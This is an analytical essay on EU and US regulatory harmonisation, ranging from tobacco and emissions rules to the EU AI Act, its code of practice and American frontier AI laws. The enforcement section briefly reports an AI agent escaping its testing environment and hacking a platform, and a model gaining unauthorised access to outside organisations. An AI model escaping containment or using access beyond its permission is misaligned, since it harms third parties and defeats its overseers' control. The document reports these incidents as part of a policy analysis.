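The effect of a stricter rule then depends on how much a country imports. If imports supply 5 percent of the market and all carry the minimum warning, the average warning covers 5.9 percent of the face of the pack (95% × 6 + 5% × 4). If they supply 80 percent, the average is 4.4 percent. The British rule still achieved most of its purpose, because the three companies that sued made most of the cigarettes sold in Britain. A small country that imported its cigarettes would have gained little from the same rule.

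A slightly larger warning costs almost nothing to print. If a rule instead added 5 percent to the cost of making a product, the government would still be legally free to exceed the minimum standard, but domestic producers would lose sales to imports that did not have to follow the rule. As those imports grew, consumers would get less of the extra protection.

Few governments seem to have tried to exceed the minimum size for warnings. Hansard (1991) records that Denmark and Germany required 4 percent. Belgium required up to 8 percent, but only for warnings in more than one language, as the directive provided. Tobacco Control Laws' *Ministero delle Finanze, et al. v. Philip Morris Belgium SA, et al* (1993) reports that, on the same day as the Gallaher judgment, the Court ruled that Italy could not require a second warning on the back of the packet. The directive thus let governments require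 larger warnings, but not more of them.

The 4 percent floor does not appear to have held most countries back. *European Community Directive on Packaging and Labelling of Tobacco Products* (Joussens, 2013) reports that many members had previously had little or no law on tobacco labelling, though it criticises the warnings as too small. The European Commission (1999) also called the labelling rules "insufficient to meet their objective". A new directive in 2001 raised the minimum to 30 percent of the front and 40 percent of the back. Imperial and British American Tobacco argued that health was a matter for member states, but the Court upheld the directive as a single-market measure, according to Marketing Week's *Imperial and BAT lose EU health warning war* (2002). A third directive, in 2014, required picture warnings on 65 percent of the front and back and expressly allowed members to require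 plain packaging. These increases in the common minimum did far more for British smokers than the extra 2 percentage points Britain had added to the original floor.

### Asking permission to be stricter

Governments have seldom used the exceptions in Article 114. Bär and Albin counted eleven notifications by the end of 1998 and only three decisions, all approving restrictions on PCP, a toxic wood preservative. Two concerned the same German rule, because the Court had annulled the first approval for poor reasoning. *Differentiated Integration or Uniform Regime* (2017) still found only a "modest number" of requests, and suggested that this may be because the grounds are narrow and the Commission and the courts interpret them rigidly. The approval rate would be misleading, because governments that expect a refusal do not apply.

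Denmark's limits on nitrites show what a successful request involves. Nitrites protect meat against the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. Denmark has long allowed less of them than the EU does. The Commission refused its request in 1999, Denmark won in court in 2003, and it has since had to renew the permission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1225* (2024) compares the limits, in milligrams of sodium nitrite added per kilogram:

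| Product | Denmark | EU until October 2025 | EU since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cooked meat products | 60 | 150 | 120 |
| Sterilised meat products | 150 | 100 | 82 |

Denmark had to justify its nitrite rules, and it submitted a new risk assessment, tests of 302 samples and figures suggesting that the rules had not harmed imports. It also reported no cases of botulism from meat since 1980. The Commission approved the Danish rules only where they were stricter than the EU's, according to Food Compliance International's *Denmark's request for maintaining its national provisions on the addition of nitrites* (2024). The EU has meanwhile moved its limits towards the main Danish one, although the Commission gave a new scientific review, not the Danish example, as its reason.

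New national rules face a harder test. In 2005 the Dutch government decided to limit soot from new diesel vehicles to 5 milligrams per kilometre, a fifth of what the EU allowed, as Bellona (2007) reported. The Commission refused to approve the limit because it saw no problem specific to the Netherlands. According to InforMEA's summary of the later appeal, the Commission was obliged to take account of available scientific data, and in 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the Commission had neglected recent Dutch figures. The ruling had little practical value because the EU had already adopted the same limit for all new diesel car models from September 2009.

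Upper Austria was less successful when it tried to ban genetically modified crops to protect organic farms and biodiversity. The EU's food safety agency found no new evidence and no unusual ecosystems there, so the Commission rejected the ban in 2003, and the courts upheld its decision. Many other regions had small farms and the same worries, and a widely shared problem does not easily count as a "specific" one. The EU relented in 2015 and let members restrict the growing of such crops for reasons unrelated to health or environmental risk. It kept its scientific approval process but stopped requiring every country to accept the result.

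### The turn to maximum harmonisation in consumer law

Most EU consumer laws of the 1980s and 1990s set minimum standards. The Commission came to see the remaining differences between national laws as a barrier to trade, since a shop selling in several countries had to follow several sets of rules. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 therefore set a single standard. It bans unfair practices in general and lists 31 that are always illegal, such as falsely claiming to be about to close down. A member state may ban other practices only if they are unfair in the particular case.

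Belgium banned combined offers, in which a customer who buys one product gets another free or at a discount. The oil company Total gave its loyalty-card holders three weeks of free breakdown assistance when they bought at least 25 litres of fuel, and VTB-VAB, which sold breakdown assistance, sued. In April 2009, in case C-261/07 and a related case, the Court of Justice ruled against the Belgian law. Combined offers were not among the 31 practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans in all circumstances, so Belgium could not prohibit them in general without examining whether each one was unfair.

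Belgium had to give up a stricter rule, but this may not have reduced consumer protection much. A competitor brought the case against Total, and a lingerie shop brought the related case against a magazine that offered its readers discounts at other shops. The ban on bundled offers protected these businesses at least as clearly as it protected customers, who often like free extras. The directive sets only a minimum for financial services, where a bundle can hide the price of a complicated product, and in 2013 the Court let Belgium keep its ban there.

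In 2008 the Commission proposed replacing four older consumer directives with one fully harmonised law. Some consumers would have lost rights they valued. British buyers, for example, could get their money back if they returned faulty goods promptly, but the proposal would have let the seller choose to repair or replace them first. After three years of negotiations, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 fully harmonised mainly the rules for online and doorstep sales. It left the older rules on faulty goods and unfair contract terms as minimum standards. The fully harmonised rules raised protection in many countries by giving online shoppers 14 days to change their minds, up from the old minimum of seven working days.

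The EU returned to maximum harmonisation in 2019 with two directives, on consumer sales and digital content, that bar "more, or less, stringent provisions" (quoted in Better Regulation, *Article 4 Level of harmonisation*, 2019). The sales directive mostly sets a single level of protection but lists points on which member states may exceed it, including by keeping guarantees longer than two years and a right to return faulty goods within a short period after delivery.

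Supporters of maximum harmonisation say that uniform rules make it cheaper for small firms to sell abroad and give consumers the confidence to buy there. In 2004 the Finnish legal scholar Thomas Wilhelmsson disputed the claim about consumer confidence. People hesitate to buy abroad because of language, distance and the difficulty of getting a refund, and few know the details of consumer law even in their own country. The claim about small firms is more convincing, although it does not show that the uniform level of protection should be low.

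The other main objection is that a single standard suits some countries badly and is hard to correct. Humphery-Jenner points out that member states differ greatly in their ability to enforce the law. In the World Bank's 2010 rankings for the rule of law, Finland was at the 100th percentile and Bulgaria at the 53rd. Uniform rules also stop governments from trying stricter rules and letting others see whether they work. If a common rule proves too weak, every country has to wait for new EU legislation.

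Maximum harmonisation has one advantage, at least in principle, for people who want high standards. Countries with strict laws must fight for a high common standard, because they cannot keep stricter laws of their own. Under minimum harmonisation, they can accept a weak common standard and keep their existing laws.

### How small cars got a stricter limit in 1989

In the 1980s, member states disagreed over how strict the EU's common limits on car exhaust should be. Under the EU's rules, a member could not refuse to admit a car that met those limits, however dirty it considered the car. Germany wanted limits like those in the United States, which in practice required a catalytic converter. Its manufacturers already fitted converters to the cars they sold in America. France, Italy and Britain were more reluctant, partly because their manufacturers made many small cars, on which the extra cost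 would be a larger share of the price.

In November 1988 a majority of governments provisionally agreed on a weak emissions standard for small cars, which allowed 30 grams of carbon monoxide and 8 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined per test. The Netherlands could not ban cars that met this standard, so it offered tax reductions to people who bought cleaner ones. The Commission first opposed the reductions and then relented. David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), treats the tax incentives as an important source of pressure, because carmakers now faced a market that might be divided, with several countries rewarding buyers of cleaner cars.

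The European Parliament added the decisive pressure in April 1989, when it voted for limits close to the American ones. The Single European Act had given it new influence over single-market laws, and the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, accepted its amendments. The governments could then adopt the stricter text by qualified majority, which took 54 of 76 votes, but could weaken it only if all twelve agreed. If they did neither within three months, the proposal would lapse.

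France's ten votes were not enough to block the stricter text, and either Denmark or the Netherlands could prevent a return to the weaker one on its own. In June the governments adopted limits of 19 grams and 5 grams, each more than a third below the November limit. They applied to all new small cars from the end of 1992, and the EU soon set similar limits for larger cars.

Underdal's law assumes that the least willing party can choose between a weak rule and none. Here, reluctant governments had to choose between a strict rule and none, and having none would have left the Dutch incentives in place. Vogel sees the case as showing how rich countries with strict rules and large markets can lead others to adopt stricter ones. Germany's market and its carmakers' experience with converters clearly mattered, but Germany had wanted similar limits for years without getting them, so its market power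 alone cannot explain the timing. Bär and Albin report that governments in other negotiations also threatened to use their right to stricter rules to raise the common level, so this exception can affect what members agree on even if they rarely use it.

### Workplace safety and the role of experts

Beenakker writes that agreements with minimum requirements "may be said to reflect the lowest common denominator". The political scientist Volker Eichener reached a different conclusion in a 1997 article on EU rules for workplace safety and the environment. The safety rules went well beyond those of the least protective member states, and some parts went beyond the law of every member state. They covered ergonomics and mental strain as well as accidents, and required employers to assess workplace risks.

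High standards appeared under both minimum and maximum harmonisation, so the choice between them did not by itself determine how high the common level was. A 1989 directive on workplace safety set minimum duties for employers. A machinery safety directive from the same year set requirements that member states could not exceed for machines sold in the single market.

Eichener credits majority voting in part, which the Single European Act had introduced for both kinds of rule, but gives much of the credit to how the Commission prepared the rules. The Commission chose which national ideas to build on and had an interest in ambitious proposals that would raise its standing. Committees of national experts, who cared about technical quality, then worked out the details. Governments with well-developed systems wanted the EU to adopt their approach so they would not have to change it. Ministers found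 it hard to reopen a technical text the experts had settled.

This way of working weakens democratic control, since ministers may not have fully understood what they were accepting. Eichener also studied mainly what the rules required, and a strict law does not prevent accidents if labour inspectors seldom enforce it. But the finding shows that countries with very different levels of protection can agree on more than the weakest of them already provide.

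The EU's record on energy taxes suggests that outcomes depended heavily on the voting rule. Tax measures still needed unanimity after 1987, even when their purpose was environmental. The Commission proposed a common tax on carbon and energy in 1992, but Britain and other members resisted it, and the governments never adopted it. In 2003 they agreed on minimum energy taxes, including a rate of 0.15 euros per gigajoule for coal that businesses burn for heating, which is less than 2 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide.

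## The EU AI Act: one level for frontier models across 27 countries

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 as a single-market law under Article 114, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. The Act sets one level of safety duties for companies that develop frontier models, and a member state has almost no way to require a higher one.

### What a member state may add

The Act's first recital, in the text from the Council of the EU, rules out national "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Gill-Pedro (2025) concludes in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* that the Act is both a floor and a ceiling for providers, the companies that develop AI and put it on the market. If France required an extra safety test, for example, a company could ask a court to set that rule aside. Gill-Pedro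 analyses high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but the reasoning fits frontier models at least as well, because their developers offer the same model across the EU.

Under an express exception in Article 2(11), member states may keep or adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. Spain, for example, could forbid employers to dismiss people on a chatbot's advice, but it could not order the chatbot's developer to retrain the model.

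Gill-Pedro argues that the Act also lets authorities do more than Article 27 requires. The article makes public bodies and some private ones assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Gill-Pedro treats this duty as a minimum because an authority that is free not to use AI at all is also free to investigate it more thoroughly. The argument is based on a 1993 judgment that left countries free to regulate how shops sell goods, provided that the rules treat domestic and imported goods alike. It is convincing for a single hospital deciding what to buy, but weaker for a national law that imposes long assessments on every public body, because the first recital also mentions restrictions on use. The courts are unlikely to settle the question soon, since Article 27 does not apply until December 2027.

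For frontier models, this leaves governments with little room.

| National measure | Would EU law allow it? |
|---|---|
| A national safety test before a model's release | No, unless the Commission gives permission under Article 114 |
| The Act's strictest duties for smaller models too | No, with the same exception |
| National fines for breaking the Act's rules on models | No, because only the Commission enforces them |
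| Stronger rights for workers whose employers use the model | Yes, under Article 2(11) |
| A public authority's refusal to use the model | Yes, on Gill-Pedro's reading |
| Measures to protect national security | Yes, because the Act leaves these to member states |

A country cannot realistically get permission for a new rule under Article 114, because the problem has to be specific to that country, and a frontier model that can help someone plan a cyberattack poses much the same danger in Vienna as in Lisbon.

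### Duties on the largest models

The Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' most advanced capabilities could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must test such a model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

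The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb gives the number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which brings the model under Article 55.

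The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the governments object within three months. This resembles an adjustment under the ozone treaty, except that it can loosen the rules as easily as tighten them. Even a fixed threshold covers more models over time as computing gets cheaper. But developers also learn to get the same capabilities from less computing, so a dangerous model could in future fall below the threshold.

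### How the code of practice fills in the law

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how quickly a company must report an incident. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice that gives these details, and published the code on 10 July 2025. The part on frontier models is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

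A company that signs this chapter must adopt a safety framework that explains how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. It must always consider four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier models. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

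Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties in Article 55 either way. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and signing does not guarantee that a developer has met the law. The code is therefore a standard way to comply, and developers may do more than it requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice".

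### Did the companies weaken the code?

The requirement to use outside testers is a good case for checking the capture claim, because companies disliked it and its wording changed between drafts.

| Text | Outside testing of systemic-risk models |
|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 114 (2024) | Internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate" |
| First draft of the code (November 2024) | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" |
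| Third draft (March 2025) | External assessment before release, unless the model is sufficiently safe |
| Final code (July 2025) | External evaluation, with two exemptions |

The wording of the law comes from the European Commission's *Recital 114*, and The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the first draft. According to a summary of the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

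Industry lobbyists had asked the drafters to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it, and only where a model posed additional risks, the company lacked enough expertise of its own, and qualified assessors were available. The final exemptions resemble the conditions on risk and assessor availability, though the third draft already had an exception for safer models. The drafters did not adopt the condition on expertise, which would have excused nearly every leading developer, since they all employ specialists in testing their own models.

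The final duty is thus weaker than in the first draft but stricter than the law, which lets companies test internally. The "similarly safe" exemption should also matter least for the most important models, since a company whose model clearly outperforms its predecessors has no comparable model to cite.

The other exemption also has a plausible reason. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and regulators are still working out what independence should mean. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which experts from 19 organisations discussed how to score evaluators' qualifications and independence from developers. A company that wants to avoid outside scrutiny could still exploit the exemption, especially if the AI Office doesn't expect it to search hard for an evaluator.

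Other changes favoured the companies. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that would have made it easier to check whether a company had kept its commitments, and tightened the reporting duties instead. Large-scale discrimination, which the first draft had listed among the systemic risks, became optional for developers to consider.

Critics objected to the companies' access as well as to the text. The European Commission offered dedicated workshops to model developers and government representatives, while the chairs planned additional ones for civil society and for companies that build on the models. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the developers a structural advantage over the others. The complaint is fair, but as in the Basel negotiations, access does not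 prove influence. The drafters also needed to know what companies could test and how.

Google and Meta complained in early 2025 that drafts of the code were too strict, and in July Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the final code went far beyond the scope of the Act. He had a point about external evaluation, where the code requires more than the Act does. If companies had captured the drafting process, it would hardly have produced this stricter duty, but they do seem to have won several concessions.

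### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code by August 2025. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the code's copyright rules. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

Most of the leading American developers could easily sign the code because it resembles what they were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the first draft appeared. Their signatures are therefore not evidence that the code is weak or that it changed much. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by Article 55, and the AI Office can ask how it complies by other means.

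### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act, after companies and some governments pressed for a pause. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* became law in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

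The package also softened companies' duty to train staff, who no longer have to be brought to a sufficient understanding of AI as long as companies take measures to support it. But the package added a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026 to AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The package did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the duties on frontier developers. But it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The removed power was one way the voluntary code could have become a common rule for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

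The package centralised supervision further by extending the Commission's sole power over general-purpose models to most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as chatbots. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. The office's capacity therefore matters more than any national regulator's. Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026.

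### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on frontier developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Detailed rules on how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

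The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

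The AI Office faced its first difficult case after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

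The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are put on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The mention of development would have little purpose if the Act covered nothing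 before release. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

If the lawyers are right, the EU would have no common safety rule for a model that is dangerous before it goes on sale. Member states might then try to write their own, since a common rule normally displaces national rules only on what it covers. Developers would reply that the Act's first recital rules out national restrictions on development too.

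### Has the common level risen?

The legal duties on frontier developers have not changed since 2024, but in practice the level has risen because the code made the duties more specific in 2025 and the Commission can now impose fines. Article 55 also requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", so developers have to do more as testing methods improve. The level therefore depends partly on what the leading companies choose to do. If they all test less, the Commission will find it harder to argue that the state of the art includes more testing.

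The level started above the lowest common denominator. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest member states, proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct, without penalties at first. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the governments needed its consent. The final law was stricter than the three countries had proposed, although the high threshold at first limited the strictest duties to a handful of developers.

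No member state appears to have given up a stricter rule for frontier models because of the Act. The ceiling has therefore done little harm so far, but it would matter if the common rules proved too weak. The delay to the high-risk rules shows the danger, because it applied in all 27 countries at once and a government that was ready earlier probably could not bring in equivalent rules of its own.

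### Do developers apply the rules outside Europe?

EU officials hoped the Act would set a worldwide standard through the "Brussels effect", in which foreign governments copy European rules or companies follow them everywhere. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the Act will have this influence and expects governments to borrow from one another instead, with the EU as one source among several. One reason is that the risks of AI are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technologies. Another is that much of the Act prescribes procedures whose content regulators have yet to settle. Crum also argues that the AI market may not be concentrated in a few giant companies, but this is less convincing for frontier models, which few companies can afford to train.

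Safety testing done for Europe covers the same model everywhere, much as a tanker keeps its double hull wherever it sails. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model during training, that knowledge is also gone in every country. Filters on a chatbot's answers are more like an airline's carbon allowances, because the company can vary them by country. It can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that could process images, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation.

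The large developers generally have one company-wide safety framework, which means much of what the code requires applies worldwide. But several of these frameworks predate the code, and some American states have since passed laws with similar duties, so it is hard to tell how much of the companies' behaviour elsewhere is due to the EU.

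## Frontier AI laws in the United States: federal floor or federal ceiling

Many of the leading frontier developers are American, but no federal statute sets safety duties for their models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that does. Congress is considering several bills covering the same companies, and the main dispute is whether states could still require more than a federal law does.

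Federal law can displace state law, which American lawyers call preemption. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. Floor preemption would displace a state deadline of 30 days but leave a deadline of 3 days in force. Ceiling preemption would displace both. The law professor William Buzbee argued in a 2007 article that a floor leaves other regulators free to add protection, whereas a ceiling makes one federal decision final. If that decision is badly designed, shaped by lobbying or out of date, no state can make up for it.

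### Two precedents from environmental law

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California, which regulated exhaust before the federal government did. California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which may refuse only on a few grounds, such as finding that the state does not need its own standards. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. The exception helped raise federal standards, which Congress brought up to roughly California's existing level in 1990.

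A state's right to set stricter rules than the federal government can depend on who controls Congress. In December 2024 the EPA approved California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Congress voted in May 2025 to cancel the approval, using a law that lets it strike down recent agency rules by simple majority. The Senate parliamentarian had advised that this law did not apply to such approvals. President Trump signed the measure on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

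States can also turn a federal floor into a ceiling. The Clean Water Act lets them protect more wetlands and streams than federal rules do. In 2013 the Environmental Law Institute counted 36 states with laws that could keep their agencies or local governments from doing so. In 13 of them, agencies generally could not exceed the federal rules at all. When the Supreme Court narrowed the federal law's coverage of wetlands in 2023, agencies in these states could not easily fill the gap. Federal law did not require states to pass these restrictions, but the federal floor was a convenient limit for legislators who wanted less regulation.

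### What the three states require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

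New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act three months earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting but differ in the details.

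| Duty on large developers | California | New York, before amendment | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as large | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
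| Report serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | In an early version | No | Every year |
| File ownership details with the state | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

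New York moved towards California's level on most of the points where New York had been stricter. It dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut its fines by 90%. It stayed stricter on reporting times and repeat violations, and it added the ownership filings.

New York and California both dropped proposed requirements for outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York's requirement met fierce opposition and was cut before the bill was signed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the change to months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

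New York's case is better evidence of industry influence than many of the others, because a stricter draft met a campaign against it and the result was weaker. But Hochul also wanted New York and California to share a benchmark, which could explain some of the changes. California's law therefore worked partly as a ceiling for New York, even though it had no legal force there.

The other two states' laws did not act as a ceiling in Illinois. Schweikert reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that lawmakers there modelled their bill on those laws, and that industry lobbyists encouraged them to create a "de facto" national standard. The lawmakers then added the annual audit. Much of the technology industry strongly opposed this, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition.

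A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois has little reason to follow three sets of procedures. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will apply the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. For instance, if a model's weights are stolen, the developer has to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and gains nothing by waiting another 12 days to tell California. The Illinois audit likewise examines a framework that the developer uses everywhere.

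The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, and that framework may not require much. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the research group LawAI argues that a company can comply with California's law without publishing anything meaningful about its safety practices, and he gives xAI's short, general framework as an example. Illinois also lets companies choose and pay their auditors, and its law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors. Bullock therefore expects auditors to compete by being undemanding.

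The Illinois law is itself a ceiling for local governments. It reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Chicago could not add its own requirements.

### From a ban on state laws to a federal floor

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without putting much in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. The order could not displace state law by itself, so it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws.

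Since then, members of Congress have drafted federal safety rules, and the bills have changed a great deal in how they would treat states with stricter laws.

| Proposal | Date | Effect on stricter state rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | June 2026 | Displaces laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Displaces rules on three subjects, with no end date |
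| Senate negotiators' draft | September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws, though the exact scope is unknown |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | November 2026 | Leaves them in force |
| SAFE AI Act, outline and then draft | November to December 2026 | Leaves them in force |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Leaves them in force |

A separate bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and would preempt state rules on the same subject, according to a summary from her office.

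#### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws by making their main duties national. But the draft made no legal distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out.

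The national version would have been weaker on some duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft used California's 15-day reporting deadline, so New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour one. The draft also left out the ownership filings. It was stricter than any state law on audits, requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to examine their risk management at least every six months.

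The draft would also have displaced some state laws without fully replacing them. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. Another law requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video, and the draft would have replaced part of that law with voluntary standards.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft took the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. One problem was that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how far courts would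 extend it. Bullock would accept "one-to-one preemption", in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports displace only state rules on those subjects.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that Obernolte introduced on 23 July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, was close to what Bullock had suggested. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce consumer and privacy law, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but supported this bill, according to a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

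The federal duties had also become stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days to 72 hours, which matches the deadline in New York and Illinois. The bill has three tiers of developer, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each model, report incidents |
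| Large | Above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million would count as large under this bill, but it would not face the heavier state duties, which apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

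The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable after a new finding. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. No state frontier AI law grants a comparable power, so the July bill would have set a ceiling well above the existing state floors in most respects.

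However, states could not have raised that ceiling later, and the June draft's three-year limit on preemption was gone. The department would have to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, which could raise them. But according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the department could also raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, which would reduce the number of companies covered. The summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds.

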